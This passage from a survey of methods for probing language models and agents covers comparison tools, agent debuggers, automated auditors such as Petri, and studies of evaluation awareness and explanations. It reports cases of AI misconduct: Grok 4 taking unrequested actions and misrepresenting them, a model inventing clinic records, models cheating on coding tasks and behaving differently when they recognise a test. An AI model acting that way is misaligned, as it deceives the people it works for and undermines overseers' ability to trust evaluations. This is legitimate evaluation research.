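1. Both models answer each prompt.
2. A third language model, the rater, compares the two answers and gives a reason. Its ratings run from 1.5 if the first answer is much better to −1.5 if the second is.
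3. The rater often repeats this several times, and the software averages the ratings. Above 0.3 the first model wins, below −0.3 the second wins, and anything between is a tie.
4. LLM Comparator has another language model condense the reasons into short points, which it groups into themes such as "is more concise".
5. The user sees each pair of answers in a table, and can filter the table by theme or type of prompt and count phrases that one model uses more often.

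The summaries can make a close decision look clear. If four of six ratings are 1 and two are −1, the average is 0.33 and the first model wins. The table then summarises only the four reasons in its favour, and the user has to open the full ratings to see the other two. Repeated ratings reduce only the variation in the rater's judgment. If each model has answered the prompt once, all six ratings compare the same two answers, and a new pair might reverse the result.

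Kahng and colleagues observed six Google employees examining comparisons from their own work, in sessions of about 45 minutes. One noticed that their model had answered a programming question with code alone, while the older model had added an explanation. They filtered the table for programming questions and found more such cases. The theme "Provide clear explanations" also favoured the older model much more often. Another participant hid the rater's scores and tried to predict them from the answers.

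The study had no comparison group. Within three months of the tool's announcement, more than 400 people had used it for over 1,000 comparisons. Developers evidently found it convenient, but these figures don't measure how often they drew the right conclusion.

Developer consoles, the web pages where programmers try out a company's models, support simpler comparisons. When Arawjo and colleagues surveyed commercial tools in 2023, few could send a prompt to several models at once, and these tested only one prompt at a time. OpenAI's Playground lets a user edit an earlier message in a chat. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues point out in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) that this works for a chat with a single model but not for a team of agents.

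### Editing a step in an agent's run

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, a free program for testing teams of agents. In one of their examples, a team had to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season and report his number of at bats. One agent planned the work, another browsed the web, and three others handled files and code. After 71 messages, the team gave a wrong answer.

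A mistake early in a run can affect everything that follows. Rewriting the original request and starting again is slow, and the new run may never reach the same situation. AGDebugger lets the user return to the step in question:

1. Before an agent handles a message, AGDebugger saves the state of every agent, including the page open in the browser.
2. The user picks a message and edits it. For example, a request to identify the player with the most walks might become an instruction to sort the batting table by walks and read the first row.
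3. AGDebugger restores the saved states, delivers the edited message and lets the agents continue from there.
4. A diagram shows the original run and each new branch next to each other.

Epperson and colleagues first had six people look for errors in two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and the other with a version that lacked resets and the diagram. Participants spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred the full version, but participants described the errors equally well with both.

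Eight more people then had 30 minutes to correct a failed run, with a list of its known errors. They rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5, but only two got the agents to the right answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 made instructions more specific, five simplified them and five changed the plan. Both people who succeeded edited an early message. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table first.

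### Why one rerun is not enough

If the agents succeed after an edit, they might have succeeded without it. If the unedited run would reach the right answer 20% of the time from the chosen step, someone who tries five useless edits, one run each, has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success. The user may also discard a useful edit, because one that raises the success rate from zero to 30% will still fail on its first run 70% of the time.

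The agent team in AGDebugger's study had consistently failed both tasks, so the two successes are less likely to be luck. But Epperson and colleagues acknowledge that one good outcome doesn't show that an edit works reliably, and several participants could not tell whether their edits had any effect. Earlier messages also stay in the agents' context and can influence them more than an edit made late in the run.

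The restored situation may also differ from the original. AGDebugger records a web page's address and the position on the page, but it can't restore everything happening on the website. Testers can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, so they need a simulated mailbox or another safe substitute.

A fairer test runs both versions many times from the same saved step and compares how often each succeeds. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, used repeated runs to investigate why an agent acted as it did. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. Among the company's files was a legal review, which revealed that the main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. These are the rates after various edits to the prompt and files:

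| Edit | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Remove the ethical concerns | 35% |
| Remove several likely reasons together | about 3% |
| Replace the surveillance with routine content | 0% |

Removing the ethical concerns had about three times the effect of any other single change. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once other reasons were gone. If several reasons are each enough to prompt a warning, removing one may change nothing, so a single edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the edited feature is irrelevant.

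How often the model gave a warning also depended on the recipient. It warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29% and landlords in 11%. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake influenced the model. But a new recipient also changes what a normal business email would contain, which might explain part of the difference. They caution that it is often hard to know what an edit has really changed.

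### Finding patterns in many runs

Repeated runs of an agent produce far more text than a person can read. A single transcript, the full record of a run, can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts* by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce built Docent to search these transcripts. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and Docent turns the description into detailed rules for deciding which runs show it. Docent can also reveal that a task was faulty, in which case the agent's failure is weak evidence about the agent.

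Docent has since become more automated. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a program that investigates a whole collection of runs, for example to explain why a new version of a model scores worse. Database queries first select the relevant runs, and a language model then reads them. The report cites the runs behind each claim, which makes false claims easy to catch. To find failures the program missed, a person would also have to read some of the runs that the report doesn't cite.

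Docent also lets testers edit an agent's behaviour or surroundings, as *Introducing Docent* explains. They can look for a pattern in existing runs, then test a possible cause by making such an edit.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated both parts. Their program, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model looks for anything unexpected in them. A second stage runs 5 to 15 experiments on each finding, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge model then rates how well the experiments support the explanation. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming them would prevent the error, and the program can check this.

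The full paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), counts an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is at most 15. With 30 responses to each version, the standard error of the change is at most about 13 points. A change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but an edit in the "no effect" group may have a small real effect.

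Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results of the edits. They don't treat the written explanations as established facts, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also tested whether another language model could predict the results of the edits. Its predictions were no better with tools that read the target model's internal activity than with the transcript alone, so running the edit is still the more dependable check.

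### Petri and other automated auditors

CHIVE begins with prompts that a researcher supplies. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has a language model invent the whole situation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation, describes the process:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. One of the built-in seeds concerns flattery of a user who is having a manic episode.
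2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target model's instructions and plays the user, and it makes up the results when the target model uses a tool.
3. The auditor continues the conversation for up to 30 turns by default. If the target model resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as flattery or deception, and cites the messages behind each score.
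5. A person reads the scores and the transcript, and decides whether the behaviour is a failure.

The auditor can go back, but it may change several things at once, so it isn't running a controlled comparison. It is also looking for a response that the judge will find concerning. It is therefore better at finding a behaviour than at explaining it.

Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds for the first release of *Petri*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that there were 181 seeds by January 2026. Each of two auditors ran every seed once, and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target model. One finding was that Grok 4 would take an action nobody had requested and then misrepresent it when questioned. Researchers noticed a high score for deception and then identified this pattern by reading transcripts.

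The scores are useful for comparing models on the same seeds, but they are not failure rates. Anthropic notes that their absolute size depends on how many seeds give the model an opportunity to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as independent of any AI company. Anthropic still uses Petri to assess its models, as it has for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Version 3.0 split the auditor and target into components that users can modify separately. It also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that tests one chosen behaviour in more depth.

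### How often people confirm the findings

Little evidence shows how often people agree that a transcript flagged by an automated auditor shows a real failure. Petri 2.0 used three judges, which can reduce the influence of any one, but all three may apply the same mistaken standard. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported Anthropic's own warning that judge models are often based on the models under test and may inherit subtle biases.

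*Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, which describes a later extension of Petri, compared judge models with human annotators only on whether the target model had mentioned being tested. The researchers then had the judge score one dimension at a time and chose the two judge models that agreed best with people. Their summary doesn't give the rate of agreement. Mentions of a test are also probably easier to judge than deception or flattery.

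In the shopping-assistant study by Park and colleagues, the program flagged failures far more often than the students did. That study used a different auditor and a different task, so its result doesn't give an error rate for Petri. To measure one, people could score a random sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's scores. The sample would have to include transcripts the judge scored low, since people who read only the high-scoring ones wouldn't find the failures it missed.

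Choosing the most alarming transcript helps find failures, but it overstates how often the model behaves that way. The same extension of Petri gave auditors up to 235 turns instead of 30, enough for a median of eight or nine branches per test. The worst branch was more concerning than the results of a more realistic audit at similar cost.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can sometimes recognise that a scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may act differently as a result. Researchers usually measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answer. The count misses cases where the model recognises the test without mentioning it, so a count of zero doesn't prove the scenario was convincing.

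Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports three sets of tests in which models' recognition that they were being tested had mixed effects on their behavior. Many researchers had expected it to make models look safer than they are. In one scenario, an agent had to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit and could do so only by inventing data. Gemini acted unethically less often when its reasoning described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a role play without real consequences. Artificial tests may therefore make a model look either worse or safer than it would be in real use.

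These results don't show that the interpretation caused the behaviour, because some scenarios may both look like puzzles and encourage misconduct. In Aditya and Gerson's test with the investor email, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test. Other researchers intervene directly, for example by inserting a statement about being tested into a model's reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such statements had little effect on open models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that they made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

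Another approach is to make the tests more realistic and see whether behaviour changes. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' mentions of a test by a median of 47.3%. Most kinds of misconduct stayed about as common, but several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Researchers who read the transcripts concluded that this was probably because the changes had also made opportunities to misbehave so inconspicuous that some models missed them.

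Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied Petri's auditor with system prompts, tools and code from real use. They measured realism by showing a judge model one audit and one real conversation and asking which was real. The judge chose the audit as the real one 4.6% of the time before the change and 32.8% afterwards. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The rate at which models cheated on coding tasks didn't change significantly.

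The later extension of Petri has the target model criticise each message from the auditor and choose the most realistic version. This roughly halved mentions of a test. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but fell slightly in GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that more gradual, detailed scenarios make the Claude models more likely to give in to user pressure. If so, the rise would be partly due to the changed conversation, not just to the models recognising the test less often.

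### Paired edits of test cues

Changing only the cue, while keeping the task the same, gives a cleaner measure of the cue's effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) places a short note before each prompt, in the same language as the prompt. One note says only that the system logs responses, another adds that an AI safety team reviews them, and a third says that the conversation is a formal safety evaluation. Comparing the first two separates the effect of mentioning a safety review from that of mentioning logging.

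For $N$ prompts, the average effect of a cue is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i^{\text{cue}} - p_i^{\text{control}}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of responses to prompt $i$ that show the behaviour, such as a refusal. Because every prompt appears in both conditions, differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. The tester can estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the $N$ differences by $\sqrt{N}$. If one prompt goes from 60% refusals to 80% and another from 20% to 10%, for instance, the average effect is only 5 points, so it is worth looking at the individual differences too.

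Some cues have small effects. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied single features of an agent's surroundings, including a tag for private reasoning that is common in safety tests. The tag had a small but detectable effect on the most capable quarter of the models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when a request was framed as hypothetical. Of 140 comparisons of different framings, 21 were statistically significant. If no framing had any effect, about seven would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A hypothetical framing can also make a request less harmful, so a change in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised a test.

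A note that announces a test shows how a model responds to the announcement, but not whether it would have recognised the test by itself. To find that out, researchers can compare tests with real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) made this comparison for GPT-5.2, which showed signs of recognising a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real conversations. In simulated deployments, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) made a similar comparison for a newer model and found normal rates in all its safety tests except those where users tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. In those tests, the model sometimes pointed out the trick, which the developers also consider useful in real conversations.

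## What people learn about a model by probing it

A tester who has found a failure knows one input that the model gets wrong, but may not be able to predict how the model will handle the next one. Most of the studies so far counted failures, and a person can collect many by accepting a program's suggestions without working out why the model fails.

To measure understanding, researchers usually ask people to predict what the model will do. Simulation accuracy is the share of new inputs for which a person's prediction matches the model's output. For $N$ inputs $x_i$, a model $f$ and a person's predictions $g(x_i)$, it is

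$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject but nothing about the model can predict 90% of its answers by always giving the correct one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore chose test inputs so that the model was right on only half of them, which lowers the score for this strategy to 50%.

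### The Polyjuice study

Wu and colleagues tested 13 graduate students who had experience with explaining models. The target model was the duplicate-question classifier that they had also used to test Polyjuice, their generator of altered sentences. Each round had three steps:

1. The student saw a pair of questions, the model's prediction and an attribution score for each word. The scores came from SHAP, which, like LIME, hides words and measures the effect.
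2. The student wrote up to ten edits, six on average, and saw the model's answer to each.
3. The student predicted the model's answers to six new edits of the same pair.

Two of the six new edits were random Polyjuice outputs. Two were written by other graduate students, who were asked to write edits that would surprise someone who had seen the scores. A program selected the last two from Polyjuice's output because the model's response to them contradicted the scores. Participants were wrong on these last two 45% of the time, give or take 6 points, compared with 50% for random guessing.

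One possible reason is that the students mostly tested words the display already marked as important, so they learned little about the rest. In 84% of their edits, they changed a word whose score was in the top 15%. If they had spread one-word edits evenly, only about 15% would have fallen on those words.

They also made mistakes about words they had tested. One student changed "help" to "play with" in "How do I help a friend who is in depression?", and the model stopped treating the two questions as duplicates. The student then expected the same result for "find", but the model still called that pair duplicates.

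The 45% error rate comes from edits selected to be surprising, so it does not estimate how often people mispredict ordinary edits. The program treated a word's score as the expected change in the model's confidence and compared it with the average change when Polyjuice edited that word. It picked one word whose edits mattered much more than the score implied and one whose edits mattered much less, then showed the most extreme edit of each. Someone who strictly followed the scores would tend to get both wrong, which raises the error rate. The students made fewer errors on the random edits.

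Wu and colleagues tested whether users would learn something from surprising edits that they hadn't found out for themselves, and the result suggests that they did. An independent rater judged 95% of these edits likely to have been written by a native speaker, compared with 85% of the edits by the other graduate students, who had needed 1.5 to 2 hours to cover 20 question pairs. But every participant saw the scores and wrote edits, so the study can't show whether writing edits improved anyone's predictions.

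### Changing a classifier's answer without being able to predict it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study in which 173 crowdworkers worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so the workers had few ideas about what the classifiers should do. One classifier was a version of BERT, and the other was a linear classifier with one weight per word.

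Each worker saw 30 hotel reviews in 90 minutes. For each one, they first guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in that label without changing the experience it described. The confidence figure updated as they typed. On 20 practice reviews, most groups also saw highlighting on the words that an attribution method rated as important. The other ten, one after every two practice reviews, had no highlighting and tested what the workers had learned.

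The workers made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the classifier's response to about 225 texts. They could still barely predict it:

| Classifier and help during practice | Correct predictions | Test reviews flipped | Fall in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no help | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear, its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, no help | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
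| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT, word weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT, the same weights and a word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

Each group had about 25 people. No kind of help produced a statistically significant gain in correct predictions, even for the linear classifier, which researchers often describe as easy to interpret.

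Editing gave a different result. For the last two groups, Arora and colleagues had trained a linear classifier to copy BERT's labels on 13,700 other reviews. It matched them 88.2% of the time. The last group also saw the 20 words that this classifier linked most strongly with each label. That group flipped about 19 percentage points more of the test reviews than the group without help (95% confidence interval 11 to 27), the only clear gain on the test reviews. Seeing the linear classifier's own weights helped people lower its confidence by about three extra points. The paper calls that gain significant, but the interval ran from −0.2 to 6.0.

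Highlighting from integrated gradients, an attribution method, helped people only while they could see it. During practice, people with the highlighting flipped the model's prediction on 23.6% of reviews, compared with 15.0% for people without help, but this advantage nearly disappeared on the test reviews. People seem to have used the highlighting to choose which words to change in a given review without learning much they could apply to others.

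People need to know less about a model to flip its prediction than to anticipate it. A worker who knows a few words that BERT associates with genuine reviews can add them to lower the model's confidence that a review is fake. To predict how BERT will label an unedited review, the worker has to judge how all its words combine. Someone can therefore become good at producing adversarial examples but still be poor at simulating the model.

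The prediction scores cover all 30 reviews, including the first few, so they may understate what people knew by the end. Because all groups could edit freely, the study compares kinds of highlighting and can't show how much people learned from editing compared with only reading examples.

### Predictions before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal used a before-and-after comparison to test the effect of explanations rather than editing. They collected 2,166 predictions of model behavior from undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The models classified sentences from film reviews and predicted incomes from census records.

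In forward simulation, people studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In counterfactual simulation, people saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, and two gave clear gains in some settings. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points (±8.8), and a method that shows a similar known example raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (±8.6). On film reviews, the changes ranged from −1.9 to 3.8 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. The −1.9 came from a method that shows a series of edits leading to a different prediction, which is close to what a tester sees when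 probing by hand.

Both the gains and the null results are uncertain. The paper reports 20 comparisons, so about one would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no explanation helped. With margins of error of around 10 points, the study could easily miss a real gain of five points.

One item shows how an explanation can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME had given each of the three changed words a weight below 0.04, so a reader would have expected the rating to stay the same. After seeing explanations, people got only seven of 13 predictions right.

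### Misplaced confidence

People may not notice when an explanation hasn't helped them. Hase and Bansal asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, so the ratings gave little or no indication of whether an explanation had helped.

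Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model trained on census data. Charts showed how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions. The researchers had planted several faults in the data, such as setting the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at 38 in the age chart. Four of the 11 noticed something odd. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

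On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. Compared with those who saw the real charts, they were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as confident in the explanations, and they considered the model about as ready for use. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what its score axis measured.

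People who said they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), and those with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model. The survey participants couldn't explore the model themselves. Kaur and colleagues suggest that tools that let users ask follow-up questions might help, but they didn't test one.

Live editing can itself mislead users. *Sibyl* (2021), a set of tools for screeners who make high-stakes decisions with the help of a model, included a panel for changing the facts of a case and seeing the new prediction. Screeners worried that users would take the results as advice, or as evidence of cause and effect in real life. They thought the panel would be more useful for reviewing past decisions.

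### From surprise to assessment

Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *What Did My AI Learn?*, describe how data scientists form beliefs about a model. They treat it as a case of sensemaking, the process by which an analyst turns scattered observations into an explanation. It has four stages, which the participants in the AdaTest++ study by Rastogi and colleagues help to illustrate:

1. Surprise: the tester sees an unexpected output. One participant noticed that the question-answering bot sometimes just restated the question.
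2. Schema: the tester groups similar cases. The same participant made a folder for these answers and another for mistakes in arithmetic.
3. Hypothesis: the tester proposes a rule and looks for evidence. A participant who suspected that the sentiment classifier would "read negativity into" explanations of stigmatised situations tried the idea on sentences about criminal records.
4. Assessment: the tester decides how well the evidence supports the rule and how much it matters for the model's use.

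Testers sometimes start at a later stage. The participants who tested the sentiment classifier began with a list of topics, so they went almost straight to grouping cases.

To evaluate the account, Cabrera and colleagues asked ten data scientists to think aloud while choosing an image-captioning model with a tool designed around the four stages. The workflow matched how the participants thought, and they discovered and checked a variety of behaviours. The study is evidence about how people reason, but a person can go through all four stages and still reach a wrong conclusion. Rastogi and colleagues didn't ask their participants to assess the model as a whole, so their study covers only the first three stages.

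### When the same person chooses the hypothesis and the edits

In interactive probing, the person who proposes a rule usually also chooses the edits that test it. This leaves room for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

Suppose a tester suspects that an inference model answers "contradiction" whenever it sees the word "not". The premise is that two dogs are running through a field. The tester tries "The dogs are not outdoors", and the model answers "contradiction". This fits the suspicion, but it is also the correct answer, so a model that handles negation well would have given it too. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

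$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid o)}{P(H_2 \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid H_1)}{P(o \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Here $H_1$ is the hypothesis that the model relies on "not", $H_2$ is the hypothesis that it handles negation properly, and $o$ is the output. If "contradiction" is equally likely under both, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the tester learns nothing, even from twenty more sentences of the same kind. "The dogs are not asleep" is a better test because the correct answer is entailment. If the chance of "contradiction" is 90% under $H_1$ and 10% under $H_2$, that answer multiplies the odds in favour of $H_1$ by nine.

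The AdaTest++ participant who requested only biased sentences about Mormons didn't make this kind of comparison. Another participant, who believed that the bot couldn't do simple arithmetic, kept adding terms such as "+ 5" to a sum until the bot got it wrong. This can show when the bot starts making mistakes, but it would eventually seem to confirm the belief for any model that gets long sums wrong. The same participant designed a better test of whether the bot invents proofs by requesting proof of both things known to be true and things known to be false.

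Researchers have proposed more remedies for the bias than they have tested. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) suggests showing users facts that conflict with the rule they are considering, and prompting them to write notes on the rules they select. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) argues that chat windows make the bias worse, because users have to scroll back to compare answers and an early, fluent explanation is hard to dislodge. It recommends displaying competing hypotheses so that users can easily disprove one. Neither paper tests whether its proposal reduces the bias.

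*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), a study of whether counterfactual explanations help people, acknowledges that some participants may have formed a wrong idea in the first round and then looked only for evidence to support it. The researchers left this possibility for later work to examine. Rastogi and colleagues also left helping people test counter-hypotheses for later work.

The closest test of a feature that might reduce confirmation bias comes from ordinary data analysis. *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (2021) reports that people judged the relationship between a variable and an outcome better when the software also charted a counterfactual subset of the data for comparison. The study didn't involve a language model or measure confirmation bias directly. Polyjuice's surprising edits might help in a similar way with text, since they show users cases that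 contradict the attribution scores. To test this, researchers would have to show the edits to only one of two groups, then compare how well each group predicts the model's answers to new inputs.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

A chat model can explain its answers, and a user may rely on the explanation instead of trying many edits. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers yes when a user asks whether dolphins swim, explaining that "all aquatic animals swim". The user would then expect a yes for starfish too. If it answers no, its explanation has misled the user. Chen and colleagues had argued in earlier work that such an explanation is ineffective even when the original answer is right, as it is for dolphins. Counterfactual simulatability is how accurately a reader predicts the model's answers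 to altered questions, like the one about starfish, where the explanation should let the reader infer the answer.

The measure is harder to apply to free text. If a model says that a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony. The reader can't predict the exact words, so the measure can only cover the summary's content.

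A high score may also mean that the answers were easy to guess. Chen and colleagues ran their test only with explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models predict first without explanations and then with them, so the researchers can measure what the explanations add. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a language model as the predictor and instructs it not to assume that the target model will answer correctly. Hase and Bansal had dealt with the same problem by balancing right and wrong outputs.

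When researchers compare predictions made with and without a model's explanations, the explanations do not always help. In *Would this change your answer?*, five language models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how edits to a prompt would affect a target model's behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, made the predictions no better than the transcript alone. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones. The trained models made specific, confident claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. The stronger predictors may have trusted the explanations when they could have worked out the answer from the transcript.

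The form of an explanation also affects how useful it is for predicting a model's behavior. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted how a question-answering model would respond to altered questions. Among attribution-based explanations, those that pointed to whole sentences in the source text helped most. Rewriting the top-ranked evidence as fluent prose gave only very small gains.

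In both of these experiments, language models made the predictions. People might learn more from the same explanations, or confident wording might mislead them more easily, as the charts misled some of the data scientists. The results therefore can't replace tests with human users.

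## Failures found by probing compared with fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark estimates how often a model fails on a stated population of inputs, such as film reviews from one website. Finding a valid failure by probing shows that the failure exists, but not how common it is. A tester can therefore find valid failures in a model whose nearly perfect benchmark score is accurate.

### Existence and rate

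Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of the inputs that people send it. The chance that a random test of $n$ inputs includes at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails on 1 input in 2,000, a 500-item test has about a 22% chance of including at least one input that triggers the failure, so most such tests would miss it.

| How often the model fails | Chance that 500 random items include a failure | Items needed for a 95% chance |
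|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | about 300 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | about 300,000 |

If the model passes all 500 items, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that limit, a model that handles a million requests a day would fail about 6,000 times a day.

A person who can guess where the model is weak needs far fewer inputs to find a failure than a random search does. Suppose the model fails on 5% of sentences with a double negative and never fails elsewhere. Someone who tries only such sentences needs 20 tries on average to find a failure. If these sentences make up 1% of all inputs, the model's overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, and a random search takes 2,000 tries on average.

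The tester learns nothing about that overall rate, though. If double negatives made up only 0.01% of inputs, the rate would be 1 in 200,000, and the tester would still need about 20 tries. To work out the overall rate, the tester would need to know how common double negatives are and how often the model fails on other inputs.

A benchmark's rate has limits too. It applies to inputs like the ones in the benchmark, and these may differ from what users send.

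### Searching where a test suite found little

The AdaTest study by Ribeiro and Lundberg included topics that an earlier CheckList suite had covered for Microsoft's sentiment service. On that suite, the service's error rate was 4% on a test that included clearly positive sentences and 0% on negated positive ones. Participants in the AdaTest study found many failures in these topics. The service labelled "Everything was freaking sensational" as negative and "I couldn't wait to leave" as positive. It got "I really liked this place" right but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

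The 0% figure was probably correct for the sentences in the suite. A template that produces "I didn't love the food" can produce hundreds of similar sentences, but it can't produce "I couldn't wait to leave".

The two methods didn't receive equal effort. The suite's tests were general ones written for several systems, while the participants searched for failures in this one and could see its scores. The suite's results also date from November 2019, so later changes to the service may explain some of the difference.

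Ribeiro and Lundberg also took a set of tests collected on Microsoft's service and ran it on Google's. Most topics revealed failures immediately, but the tests about immigration revealed none. After one round of new suggestions, they found that Google's service labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. They added the new tests to the set and ran it on Amazon's service, which passed the whole immigration topic. One more round found related failures on sentences such as "I am a DREAMer" (someone who came to the United States illegally as a child). A saved set of probes is a small fixed benchmark, and in this case it missed failures that one more round of probing found.

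### Comparisons with equal effort

In Ribeiro and Lundberg's timed study, experts had equal time with AdaTest and CheckList and wrote new tests with both. The study therefore compared two ways of probing with each other, not with a fixed benchmark.

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers either to write questions in the usual way or to try to fool a model, which was BERT for one group and ELECTRA for another. All groups worked from the same Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions per passage and earned a base rate of $0.75 for each set of five. Workers trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

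Workers who tried to fool BERT wrote questions that were only slightly harder than ordinary ones. The researchers took passages where at least one question had fooled BERT, then randomly sampled questions written against it, including unsuccessful attempts, and an equal number of ordinary questions. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 29.6% of the questions written against it and 32.5% of the ordinary ones. RoBERTa, which none of the workers had seen, scored 28.6% and 32.7%. Because the sample came only from passages where someone had fooled BERT, it should make the questions written against BERT look harder than they were overall.

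At a similar cost, ordinary questions revealed nearly as many wrong answers as adversarial ones, but they may not have revealed the same kinds of failure. Kaushik and colleagues found that more of the adversarial questions required reasoning about numbers. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, so some of the wrong answers may come from bad questions.

### Contrast sets

Contrast sets turn label-flipping edits into a fixed benchmark. Wu and colleagues made some with Polyjuice. Crowdworkers labelled the variants, and the researchers removed those whose label had not changed, which were 40% to 63% of the total, depending on the task. They then tested several publicly available classifiers. These are the results for the best classifier on each task:

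| Task | Accuracy on the originals | Accuracy on the contrast set | Drop | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8% | 84.9% | 8.9 points | 76.1% |
| Inference | 91.6% | 72.3% | 19.3 points | 56.4% |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5% | 75.3% | 12.2 points | 61.1% |

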